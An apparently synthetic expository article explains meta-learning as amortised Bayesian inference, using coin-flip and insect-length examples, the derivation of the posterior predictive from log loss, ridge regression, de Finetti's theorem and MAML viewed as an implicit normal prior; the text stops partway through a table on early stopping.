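# Meta-learning as amortised Bayesian inference: from learned priors to pretrained sequence predictors

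## What are meta-learning, Bayesian inference and amortisation?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the part of machine learning that deals with systems whose ability to learn improves with practice. Such a system trains on many small problems of one kind and is judged by how fast it then learns a new one. Bayesian inference is a statistical method that starts with a probability for each possible explanation of some data and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as the data come in. If a network trains on enough problems from one source, and the training goes well, its predictions on a new problem from that source come close to those of a Bayesian who knew the source exactly, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network. The work of inference happens in advance, during training, which statisticians call amortisation.

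### Where a learner's bias comes from

Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 will answer 5. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that 29 fits just as well, because the polynomial t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 29 at t = 1 to 5. The preference for 5 must therefore come from something the learner had before seeing the four numbers.

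In machine learning, this is called inductive bias, a neutral term. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, defined bias as anything that influences how a learner generalises from its training examples, and noted that a learner without any would do no better than random guessing on new cases. David Wolpert and William Macready later proved that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, conclude from this that "optimal" has no definite meaning for a learner until someone states which problems it will face.

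Usually an expert supplies the bias by hand, by choosing features or a model. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) analyses the alternative, in which the learner samples many related tasks from an environment and searches for a bias that suits them all. It proves that, under certain restrictions, a bias that works on sufficiently many training tasks also works on new tasks from the same environment. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) gives a physical example. Objects fall differently on different planets because the strength of gravity changes, but the equations of motion stay the same. A learner that has picked up the equations from other planets needs only a few observations on a new planet to estimate the strength of its gravity.

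### Tasks, episodes and two loops

A task is one learning problem, such as predicting the flips of a coin with an unknown chance of heads. An episode is one training sequence or small dataset generated by a single task, such as a hundred flips of that coin. The context is the data from the current task that the model has received before it makes a prediction. Tasks are drawn from a distribution called the task prior. For coins, this might mean picking one at random from a box that holds coins with every possible chance of heads.

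*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a repeated cycle. Each cycle clears the network's memory, picks a coin from the box, flips it to produce a sequence, and then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower its prediction error on that sequence. The error measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong produces a large loss.

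This cycle involves two kinds of learning. The outer loop runs across coins and changes the weights. The inner loop runs within one episode, where the forecasts should improve over successive flips as evidence about that coin builds up. In some methods, the inner loop briefly trains the weights on the task's examples. In others, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts only through its internal activity as it processes the context, which is called in-context learning.

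Ordinary training, by contrast, would use one coin throughout. A network that only ever sees flips of a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads can learn to output 0.7 every time and ignore its input. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of learning from meta-learning, in which the network trains on many different coins. No constant output then works well, and the network can reach a low error only by inferring the current coin's bias from its flips. The wider field uses the term more loosely, and the survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) warns that researchers have applied it inconsistently.

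### Bayesian inference with one coin

Let θ be the coin's chance of heads. Bayesian inference needs a prior p(θ), which gives the probability of each value of θ before any flip, and a likelihood p(D | θ), which gives the probability of the data D for a given θ. Suppose the prior is uniform, so all values between 0 and 1 are equally probable, and four flips produce three heads. For any particular order of the results, the likelihood is θ³(1 − θ).

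Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is one:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The left-hand side is the posterior. For this coin, the integral is 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20, so the posterior density is 20θ³(1 − θ). It peaks at 3/4, but much of its mass lies lower, since a fair coin also gives three heads in four tosses fairly often.

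To forecast the next flip, a Bayesian does not pick one value of θ. The forecast averages over all of them in proportion to their posterior probability, and the result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(heads | D) = ∫ θ · 20θ³(1 − θ) dθ = 20 (1/5 − 1/6) = 2/3

In general, the forecast after h heads in n flips is (1 + h)/(2 + n), which is known as Laplace's rule. For three heads in four flips, this gives (1 + 3)/(2 + 4) = 2/3. The uniform prior acts like one imaginary head and one imaginary tail added to the real flips. A different prior gives a different forecast from the same data. If the coins come from a mint that makes them nearly fair, the prior might be worth fifty imaginary heads and fifty imaginary tails, and the forecast would be (50 + 3)/(100 + 4), or about 0.51.

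Meta-learning can avoid most of the philosophical argument about what a prior is. Many philosophers take it to be a degree of belief, but in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) the prior is objective, and drawing from it means selecting a task from the environment. The forecast of 2/3 can then be read as a frequency. If we repeatedly draw coins from the uniform box, flip each four times, and keep those that show exactly three heads, about two thirds of the kept coins will land heads on the fifth flip.

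So 2/3 is the best possible forecast for that pile without further information. With natural logarithms, its average log loss is 0.637, against 0.654 for a forecast of 3/4, the raw proportion. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the one with the lowest expected loss when tasks come from the stated prior. Under log loss, it is always the posterior predictive distribution. The gap to Bayes is the amount by which another model's expected loss exceeds that minimum on the same data. For the forecast of 3/4, the gap is 0.017.

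### Many tasks with a shared source

The coin calculation assumes that the prior is known. When it is not, data from other tasks can help, as in this example, adapted from a simpler version in Binz and colleagues. A biologist finds a new insect species and measures three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Suppose that lengths within a species are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and that the mean lengths of species are normally distributed around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The specimens average 14.3 cm, but Bayes' rule gives an estimate of about 13.8 cm for the species mean, because most species have a mean length below 14.3 cm.

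This is a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each task has its own parameters (the mean length of one species), drawn from a shared distribution with parameters of its own (the 10 and the 3). If the shared parameters are unknown, a fully Bayesian approach gives them a prior too and infers everything together. Empirical Bayes instead estimates them from the data of many tasks and then treats the estimate as fixed. With three specimens from each of many species, the species averages would have a variance of about 10.3, of which 2²/3, or 1.3, is noise from measuring so few individuals. Subtracting this noise leaves 9, the square of the 3 that the biologist was missing. Empirical Bayes ignores any remaining error in the estimate, which matters little with a thousand species but can matter a lot with five.

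Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, give the general form. Write η for the shared parameters, θⱼ for those of task j and Xⱼ for its data. Empirical Bayes chooses the η that maximises

p(X | η) = ∏ⱼ ∫ p(Xⱼ | θⱼ) p(θⱼ | η) dθⱼ

Each factor is the probability of one task's data, averaged over every parameter value that the task might have had.

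This integral is usually hard to compute. It has a simple solution for coins and insects because the prior and the likelihood combine into a formula of a familiar type, but Ortega and colleagues note that such cases are exceptions. If θⱼ stands for the weights of a neural network, no such formula exists. A grid with ten values for each of only a hundred weights already has 10¹⁰⁰ points, far too many to evaluate by brute force. Random sampling from the prior works little better, since almost all the sampled weight settings fit the data badly and add next to nothing to the total. The denominator of Bayes' rule contains the same kind of integral, so the posterior for a single task is also hard to compute.

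### Paying for inference once

Statisticians have two standard ways to approximate a posterior they can't compute exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk through the parameter values, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The random walk becomes exact if it runs for long enough, though it scales poorly with model size, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). Variational inference is usually faster, but its accuracy is limited by how closely the chosen family can match the posterior.

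In their usual form, both start from scratch with each new dataset. That is tolerable for one clinical trial but a serious burden when there are many datasets. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) describes a NASA satellite whose instrument records about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide.

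Amortised inference trains a network once to map data straight to the result of the inference, so that each new dataset needs only a single pass through the network. The word comes from accounting, where to amortise a cost is to write it off gradually. For estimating parameters, Zammit-Mangion and colleagues call a speed-up of at least a hundredfold typical. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (2024) reports timings for a network that infers cause-and-effect mechanisms from a dataset. Training took 30 hours, and each new dataset then took at most a minute, while the comparable method that refits every time needed about half an hour. For 360 datasets, that is at most 36 hours with the network and about 180 with refitting. On these figures, the network saves time overall only after about 62 datasets.

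Amortisation affects accuracy as well as speed. Training lowers the average error over the datasets that the prior generates, so a dataset that the prior rarely generates has little influence on the network. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, found that the errors remaining after heavy training lie mostly in such rare cases. A random walk that starts afresh on a rare dataset does not have this particular weakness.

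### What training can supply

People use "meta-learning" for methods that learn quite different parts of this machinery. The coin makes the differences visible.

Training can supply the prior. Suppose a statistician uses the records of a thousand coins to estimate that this mint's prior is equivalent to fifty imaginary heads and fifty imaginary tails. She learns only those two numbers, and then applies the usual formula to the next coin. Methods that learn a good starting point for gradient descent arguably belong here too, although showing in what sense a starting point is a prior takes some work.

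Training can also produce the inference procedure. Someone writes down the prior and the likelihood, simulates data from them, and trains a network to turn a sequence of flips into a posterior. For three heads and a tail, the network would output 4 and 2, the parameters of the beta density 20θ³(1 − θ). Much of the work that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues review takes this form.

Alternatively, training can supply a predictor that contains both. The network receives the flips and returns 0.667. It need not output a posterior, and it has no explicit prior that we could inspect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes such a model as approximating the posterior predictive rule without explicitly running Bayes' rule at test time. Calling the model Bayesian is first a claim about its outputs, and leaves open how it computes them.

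Mittal and colleagues write all of these methods as one expression, f(x, g(D)), where g summarises the task's data D and f uses that summary to make a prediction for a query x. With a learned starting point, g is gradient descent, and training determines only where it starts. With a learned optimiser, g is itself a trained network. With in-context learning, g passes the examples along unchanged and f does the rest of the computation. Mittal and colleagues concede that the split is not unique, because any computation in g could move into f.

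The choice still matters in practice. When the mint changes its machines, a statistician who has estimated the prior separately can replace it and keep the formula, but a network that learned everything together has no separate prior to replace. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) raises this objection to ordinary in-context learning, where training fixes the balance between prior and likelihood and the user cannot adjust it directly.

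### Uncertainty about the task and about the weights

In a Bayesian neural network, unlike the coin predictor, the unknown quantity is the network's own weights. A dataset updates a prior over the weights to a posterior, and a prediction averages the outputs of many networks whose weights are drawn from that posterior. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses 100 such networks. The coin predictor has one set of weights, which stays fixed after training. If it answers 2/3 where the raw proportion is 3/4, the less extreme prediction reflects uncertainty about the coin.

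The two kinds of uncertainty respond to different data. Hülskamp and colleagues work with prior-data fitted networks, which train on synthetic datasets from a chosen prior to output its posterior predictive distribution. They point out that a posterior over the weights of such a network collapses onto the best-performing settings as the number of training datasets grows. By contrast, the posterior over a coin's bias after four flips is just as wide after a billion training episodes as after a thousand, and only more flips of that coin will narrow it.

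One network can be subject to both. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, as a rough stand-in for averaging over a weight posterior. This improved the standard log score on real datasets by 1.7 to 3.1 per cent when context sizes were within the training range. Separately trained networks still disagreed on a small share of cases, and neither more training data nor larger networks eliminated the disagreement.

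## Why does training across many tasks produce a Bayesian predictor?

When a network trains on many tasks, its loss on an episode depends only on its forecasts and the data, not on which task produced them. To minimise this loss on average, the network must therefore predict well without being given the task's identity, and the best forecast under that constraint is the posterior predictive distribution. The proof takes a few lines of standard information theory, but a real network can violate any of its conditions.

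### From the training loss to Bayes' rule

To make an episode, the training program draws a task θ from the task prior P(θ) and then a sequence x = x₁, …, x_T from P(x | θ). Write x_<t for everything before step t, and π(x) for the probability that the predictor gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its successive forecasts π(x_t | x_<t). The log loss over the episode is −log π(x), and its average over both draws is

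expected loss = −Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) log π(x)

Ortega and colleagues start from this expression. Since θ appears in the weights but not inside the logarithm, we can sum over θ first. That gives the mixture P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ), the probability of the sequence for someone who knows the prior but not the task. Adding and subtracting Σ_x P(x) log P(x) then splits the loss in two:

expected loss = −Σ_x P(x) log P(x) + Σ_x P(x) log (P(x) / π(x))

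The first sum is the entropy of the mixture P. It is the loss from forecasting with P itself, and it does not depend on π. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to π, the average extra loss from forecasting with π when the data follow P. This divergence is never negative, because ln u ≤ u − 1 for any positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π(x)/P(x) and averaging over x drawn from P shows that minus the divergence is at most Σ_x (π(x) − P(x)), which is at most zero. The loss is therefore smallest only when π equals P on every sequence that the prior can produce.

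It remains to turn P into forecasts. The probability of the next item is a ratio of two mixture probabilities:

P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x_<t | θ) P(x_t | θ, x_<t) / P(x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t)

The last step uses Bayes' rule to replace P(θ) P(x_<t | θ) / P(x_<t) with the posterior P(θ | x_<t). Dividing one mixture probability by another therefore gives the posterior predictive distribution.

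We cannot compute the sum over all sequences in practice, so training replaces it with an average over sampled episodes. The program uses θ to generate each episode, then discards θ before the network sees the data. Ortega and colleagues point out that this sampling averages over tasks, which would otherwise require a hard integral. If the network received θ as an extra input, the same loss would teach it P(x_t | θ, x_<t) instead, which doesn't help it predict a coin whose θ is unknown.

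Many tasks, such as regression, also have inputs. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) states the theorem for this case. The context is a set of labelled examples, the loss is computed only on the label of a new query, and the unique minimiser is the posterior predictive distribution of that label.

### Two coins

A box might hold two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on these two biases. The transformer's forecasts closely follow the Bayesian ones.

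Before any flip, the right forecast is 0.5. Suppose the first flip lands heads. The 0.8 coin does this four times as often as the 0.2 coin, so its posterior probability is 0.8, and the forecast for the next flip is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

With base-2 logarithms, log loss is measured in bits, and a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of exactly one bit whatever the outcome. After one head, a forecast q has an average loss of −0.68 log₂ q − 0.32 log₂(1 − q), which is 0.904 bits for q = 0.68, 0.962 for q = 0.8 and 1 for q = 0.5. A forecast of 0.8 is based only on the likelier coin. Its average loss is 0.058 bits higher than that of the 0.68 forecast, which accounts for both coins. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this context.

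Counting gives the same answer without computing a posterior. The table shows the expected results of a thousand training episodes, 500 for each kind of coin.

| First two flips | 0.8 coin | 0.2 coin | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| heads, tails | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| tails, heads | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| tails, tails | 20 | 320 | 340 |

Of the 500 episodes that begin with heads, 340 continue with heads, a fraction of 0.68. The network is trained only on the last column, which is enough to compute this fraction. Ortega and colleagues describe these data as already filtered by Bayes' rule, because the flip that follows a given context is a sample from the posterior predictive distribution.

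Counting quickly becomes impractical because 20 flips already give more than a million possible contexts, most of them rare. A network therefore has to apply what it learns from one context to others, and the theorem does not establish how well it will do so.

The best achievable loss falls as the context grows. For this box, it is 1 bit for the first flip, 0.904 for the second and 0.855 for the third, approaching 0.722, the entropy of a coin whose bias is known. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) shows, for a similar problem with more than two outcomes, that this minimum never rises with context. For the second flip, not knowing the coin adds 0.904 − 0.722 = 0.182 bits to the loss. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (2021) identifies this kind of excess as a mutual information, which measures how much the next outcome would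 still reveal about the task's parameters given the data so far.

### Other losses and ridge regression

The optimal prediction depends on the loss. If training rewarded only the share of correct guesses, the best strategy after seeing one head would be to always guess heads, which is right 68 per cent of the time. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same guess, so rewarding accuracy alone would not teach the network to forecast 0.68. Guessing at random with the correct forecast probabilities is less accurate than always guessing the most probable outcome. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) gives the example of an outcome with a 90 per cent probability, where random guessing of this kind is right 82 per cent of the time and always guessing the most probable outcome is right 90 per cent of the time.

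Regression usually uses squared loss. For a fixed context D and a forecast m, the expected squared error splits into

E((y − m)² | D) = Var(y | D) + (E(y | D) − m)²

Only the last term depends on m, and it is zero when m is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. Squared loss therefore determines only this mean, whereas log loss determines the whole distribution. For a coin, both losses determine the same thing, because the mean of a variable that is 1 for heads and 0 for tails is the probability of heads.

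Linear regression gives a familiar formula. Suppose each task has a weight vector w, with independent normal components of mean zero and variance τ², and outputs y = xᵀw plus normal noise of variance σ². The logarithm of the posterior density of w is then, up to a constant,

−(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)² − (1/2τ²) ‖w‖²

Because the log posterior is quadratic in w, the posterior is normal and its mean is at its peak. The posterior mean therefore minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)² + λ‖w‖², with λ = σ²/τ². This is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With the inputs stacked as the rows of X, the solution is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that noisier data raise λ and pull the weights towards zero, while a wider prior lowers λ and gives the data more influence. A network trained on many such tasks with squared loss should therefore learn to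 make ridge predictions with the right penalty without being given its value.

The insect species from the previous section is the simplest case, with a single constant input of 1. The three specimens exceed the prior mean of 10 cm by 6, 2 and 5 cm, and λ is 2²/3² = 4/9. Ridge regression gives (6 + 2 + 5)/(3 + 4/9) = 3.8 cm above the prior mean, or 13.8 cm, the same as Bayes' rule gave.

### The price of not knowing the task

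How much does a Bayesian lose to a rival who knows the true task θ* from the start? If the prior is a list of separate tasks, there is a bound that holds for every sequence, lucky or unlucky. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them belongs to the true task, so P(x) ≥ P(θ*) P(x | θ*). Taking logarithms gives

−log P(x) + log P(x | θ*) ≤ −log P(θ*)

The total excess loss is at most −log P(θ*), where P(θ*) is the prior probability of the true task. Ortega and colleagues divide this bound by the length t to show that the average excess loss per step shrinks like 1/t. Their paper prints the resulting bound as (1/t) log P(θ*), which is negative and cannot be correct, so a minus sign is missing.

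For the two coins, the limit is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit over the whole sequence, whatever its length. For a thousand equally likely coins, it would be about 10 bits. The limit is higher for a rare task because its prior probability is lower.

With a continuous prior, each exact value of θ has probability zero, so the bound is useless and we need a different calculation. The uniform prior over biases gives a particular sequence with h heads in n flips the probability 1/((n + 1)·C(n, h)), where C(n, h) is the number of orders in which h heads can occur. No coin can give that sequence a probability above 1/C(n, h), because all C(n, h) orders are equally likely and their probabilities sum to at most one. The excess is therefore at most log₂(n + 1), or about 8 bits for 256 flips, and this limit grows slowly with n.

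Feder and Urbanke measured how much a more accurate prior reduces loss when predicting flips of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, a Bayesian predictor whose prior included only these two biases lost 2.290 bits less than one with a uniform prior. The losses of transformers trained on the two priors differed by nearly the same amount.

### When the theorem applies

The theorem is about the best of all possible predictors, but training can only find predictors that the architecture allows. For example, if a network receives only the latest flip, the best it can do is forecast heads with probability 0.68 after a head and 0.32 after a tail. Its loss stays at 0.904 bits per flip, while the Bayesian predictor's falls towards 0.722. More training cannot help, because the network never receives the earlier flips. Ortega and colleagues call a problem realisable when the architecture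 can represent the optimal predictor.

Even if a network can represent the Bayesian predictor, training still has to find weights that implement it. *From Approximation to Emergence* discusses theorems that transformers can approximate very broad classes of learning rules, including ridge regression, but emphasises that these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent finds them.

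Training must also keep drawing new tasks from one stable prior. If it reuses the same ten coins throughout, the loss favours a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only those ten coins. If the contents of the box change during training, it is unclear which prior the network should adopt. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class, and they say this limits what their results imply for language models.

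The remaining condition is that the test data could also have occurred in training. If the box held only two-headed and two-tailed coins, no training episode would ever contain both a head and a tail. The loss would then not constrain the forecast after such a context, and Bayes' rule would give zero divided by zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) constructs a smooth function that equals zero at every input seen in training and one at an input outside the training distribution. Adding a multiple of this function to a predictor's output score doesn't change its predictions on the training inputs, but can shift the score at the outside input by any amount. A real network's prediction there depends on its architecture and how it was trained.

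Other contexts are possible but too rare to appear in training. With the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, exactly fifty heads in a hundred flips comes up about once in 60 billion episodes. Bayes' rule gives a forecast of 0.5 for the next flip, but no realistic training run will include this case. A fair coin, which is not in the box, produces that result about 8 per cent of the time.

### How much training is enough

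The theorem describes the limit of unlimited episodes and a perfect search. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) analyses how far a network is from that limit after finite training. For each task, the program picks one of several types of function, such as linear or curved, draws a function f of that type, and supplies noisy examples of it. The predictor estimates f at a new point, and its risk is the average squared error over contexts of every length up to p.

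They split this risk exactly:

risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the mean squared difference between the network's output and the posterior mean. Better training or a larger network can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about f that remains even for a perfect Bayesian, and only a longer context reduces it. This decomposition is the squared-loss counterpart of the split into divergence and entropy, and both hold for any architecture.

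Their upper bound on the Bayes gap is much more specific. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here N is the number of training prompts, each with its own task, m is the number of features the network computes from each example, and d is the number of input dimensions plus one. The exponent α, at most 1, describes how smoothly the Bayesian answer changes as the examples change. Adding features reduces the first term because they approximate the optimum better, but raises the second because they take more data to estimate. The last term does not depend on p, so longer training prompts cannot fully replace new tasks, just as flipping one coin a thousand times gives little information about the other coins in the box.

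The assumptions behind this bound are strong. The network in the proof encodes each example separately, averages the codes and feeds the average to a second network. It therefore weights all examples equally, whereas a standard transformer can use attention to give some more weight than others. Wakayama and Suzuki say that they could not extend the proof to standard attention, where the weights depend on the whole prompt. The proof also requires inputs and task functions to be bounded, and a small change to one example must change the Bayesian prediction only slightly, by an amount that shrinks as the context grows. Finally, the bound assumes that training finds the parameters that minimise the training loss.

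The rate may also be slow. With the best choice of m, α = 1 and one input dimension, the part of the bound that depends on pN halves when the data grow fourfold. With ten input dimensions, halving it takes about ninety times as much data. The bound is an upper limit, so real networks may learn faster. In experiments with a standard transformer, a formula of this shape explained 91 per cent of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas with N or p alone explained 3 per cent or less. This comparison is fairly lenient because the pooled measurements varied both N and p. Wakayama and Suzuki do not claim that the exponents are tight.

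They also bound the posterior variance. If the types differ enough for each example to favour the true one on average, the probability of the wrong types falls exponentially with context length. The problem then becomes about as hard as if the type had been known from the start. In their experiments with two types, about three examples were often enough.

### From a predictor back to a prior

The argument so far goes from a prior to a predictor, but it can also go from a predictor to a prior. Sequences of flips of a coin drawn from the box are exchangeable, meaning that their probability does not depend on the order of the results. For a given coin, the probability of a sequence of a given length depends only on the number of heads, and averaging over coins does not change that.

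*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) relies on a converse that Bruno de Finetti proved. If a predictor's forecasts, multiplied together, give the joint distribution of an exchangeable sequence of unlimited length, then under mild conditions they are the posterior predictive distribution for some prior over θ. The predictor's outputs are therefore Bayesian even if nobody specified a prior.

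A predictor can meet the conditions of de Finetti's theorem and still have the wrong prior. Laplace's rule, for example, is exchangeable and corresponds to the uniform prior. After ten heads in a row, it forecasts a probability of 11/12, or 0.917, for another head, although no coin in the two-coin box has a probability of heads above 0.8.

The network that receives only the latest flip assigns different probabilities to the same flips in a different order. It gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.109, and heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.051. No prior over coins can produce these forecasts, because any such prior would give both sequences the same probability.

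Checking every possible order is hopeless for long sequences, so Falck and colleagues use a weaker requirement, the martingale property. It demands that, for any context z₁, …, z_n and any k ≥ 1,

P(Z_{n+1} = z | z₁, …, z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z | z₁, …, z_n)

In other words, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one. If the predictor generates further observations itself and conditions on them, its forecast may move up or down in a single run but must stay the same on average. After one head, the two-coin Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 0.68. Generating a second head raises this to 0.765 and generating a tail lowers it to 0.5, and the average, 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5, is again 0.68. For the network given only the latest flip, the average after one generated flip is 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32, or 0.565, so its average forecast falls from 0.68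 without any new data.

Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but some predictors with the property are not exchangeable. Consider a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and after each flip moves halfway towards the result, to 0.75 after a head and 0.25 after a tail. The expected next forecast always equals the current one, so the property holds. Yet this forecaster gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.047 and tails, heads, heads a probability of 0.078, whereas an exchangeable predictor would give both the same probability. The property therefore does not prove that a predictor is Bayesian, but its absence rules out every Bayesian model for exchangeable data, which is why Falck and colleagues could use it to test language models. This reasoning does not extend to data such as weather records, where the order carries information and a good forecast for tomorrow should differ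 from one for next week.

The property also makes it possible to recover a posterior from a predictor that only outputs the next forecast. If a predictor with this property keeps generating flips, its forecasts settle down in each run, and the distribution of their final values across runs serves as a posterior. For the two-coin Bayesian after one head, about 80 per cent of runs would settle at 0.8 and the rest at 0.2.

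### The same outputs from different computations

None of this determines how a network computes its forecasts. In the two-coin box, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four. One network could store the posterior probability and update it after every flip. Another could track d, the number of heads minus the number of tails, and compute its forecast as (0.8 × 4^d + 0.2)/(4^d + 1). A third could store the entire sequence and recount it for each forecast. All three output 0.68 after one head and have the same loss on every sequence, so the loss does not favour one over another.

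Ortega and colleagues note that the training objective does not favour the most compact memory, and that training runs starting from different random weights can produce different internal states. Feder and Urbanke report close matches in loss, but likewise caution that equal loss does not show that a transformer computes a posterior.

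## In what sense does gradient-based meta-learning learn a prior?

Gradient-based meta-learning trains the starting weights of a network so that a few steps of gradient descent on a new task lead to good predictions. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, those steps find exactly the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred on the starting point. In a neural network, this holds only approximately. The implied prior differs from task to task and weakens with each further step.

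### Learned rules and shared priors

One line of research behind these methods began with Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis and a 1991 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier on learning a synaptic learning rule. They gave the procedure that changes a network's connections parameters of its own, so that training could improve the procedure itself.

Other researchers started from statistics. Jonathan Baxter treated the task prior as unknown and gave the learner a distribution over possible priors, which it updates as it is trained on more tasks. In 1998, Tom Heskes used a hierarchical Bayesian model to solve very many similar tasks. The model learned shared parameters that constrained the parameters of each task, much as the typical length of a species constrained the estimate for the new insect in the first section. Grant and colleagues note that the two approaches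 developed separately, and they connect them through a single algorithm.

### The MAML algorithm

That algorithm is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* for any model trained by gradient descent. It keeps the learning rule fixed and trains only the starting weights, η.

In each round, the program samples several tasks and draws a few examples from each. For task j, a copy of the network starts at η and takes one or more gradient steps on those examples. With one step of size a, the adapted weights are

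θⱼ = η − a ∇Lⱼ(η)

where Lⱼ is the loss on the examples. The program then draws fresh examples from the same task and measures the loss L′ⱼ of the adapted copy on them. The outer loop changes η to reduce the sum of these held-out losses:

minimise over η: Σⱼ L′ⱼ(η − a ∇Lⱼ(η))

Because θⱼ depends on η through a gradient, the outer update must differentiate a gradient. The chain rule multiplies the gradient of the held-out loss by I − aHⱼ, where Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of Lⱼ. A first-order version of MAML leaves this factor out, which reduces computation. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first-order version has no guarantee of global convergence, but it is easier to implement and needs less computation than methods that adapt through a network's memory.

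The best starting point for adaptation can be far from the weights that do best without it. Suppose that each task has a single parameter θ and a loss of (c/2)(θ − b)², where b is the best value and c is the curvature. Half the tasks have b = 0 and c = 1, and the other half have b = 1 and c = 5. Without adaptation, θ = 0.83 gives the lowest average loss. If each task gets five gradient steps of size 0.1, and the held-out loss has the same shape as the training loss, MAML's best starting point is θ = 0.014. This is close to the best value for the tasks with c = 1 because gradient descent covers only 41 per cent of the distance to the best value in those tasks, compared with 97 per cent in the tasks with c = 5.

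### From the marginal likelihood to a point estimate

This algorithm is defined without probability distributions over weights. Grant and colleagues introduce them through empirical Bayes, which requires an integral over each task's parameters that is intractable for a neural network.

They replace the integral with a point estimate, a single set of parameters θ̂ⱼ for each task. This gives

−log p(X | η) ≈ −Σⱼ log p(X′ⱼ | θ̂ⱼ)

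where X′ⱼ stands for the held-out examples. If θ̂ⱼ is the result of a gradient step from η, and the loss is log loss, the right-hand side is the MAML objective.

This substitution proves little on its own, because θ̂ⱼ could come from any procedure that turns a starting point and some data into parameters. The case for a prior depends on whether a few gradient steps produce a result that Bayes' rule would also give.

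### Early stopping in one dimension

For the loss (c/2)(θ − b)², the gradient is c(θ − b). Each step of size a therefore multiplies the remaining distance to b by 1 − ac, and after k steps from η the parameter is

θ_k = (1 − ac)^k η + (1 − (1 − ac)^k) b

This is a weighted average of the starting point and the value that fits the data best.

A Bayesian with a normal prior of mean η and variance q also arrives at a weighted average. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood, the most probable parameter minimises

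(c/2)(θ − b)² + (1/2q)(θ − η)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the prior mean η a weight of 1/(1 + cq). The two answers agree when 1/(1 + cq) = (1 − ac)^k, which means

q = ((1 − ac)^−k − 1)/c

Stopping after k steps therefore has exactly the same effect as a normal prior with this variance. The table gives some values for a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Implied variance, c = 1 | Weight on the start, c = 1 | Implied variance, c = 5 | Weight on the start, c = 5 |
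|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 6.2 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 0.12 | about 210,000 | about 0.000001 |

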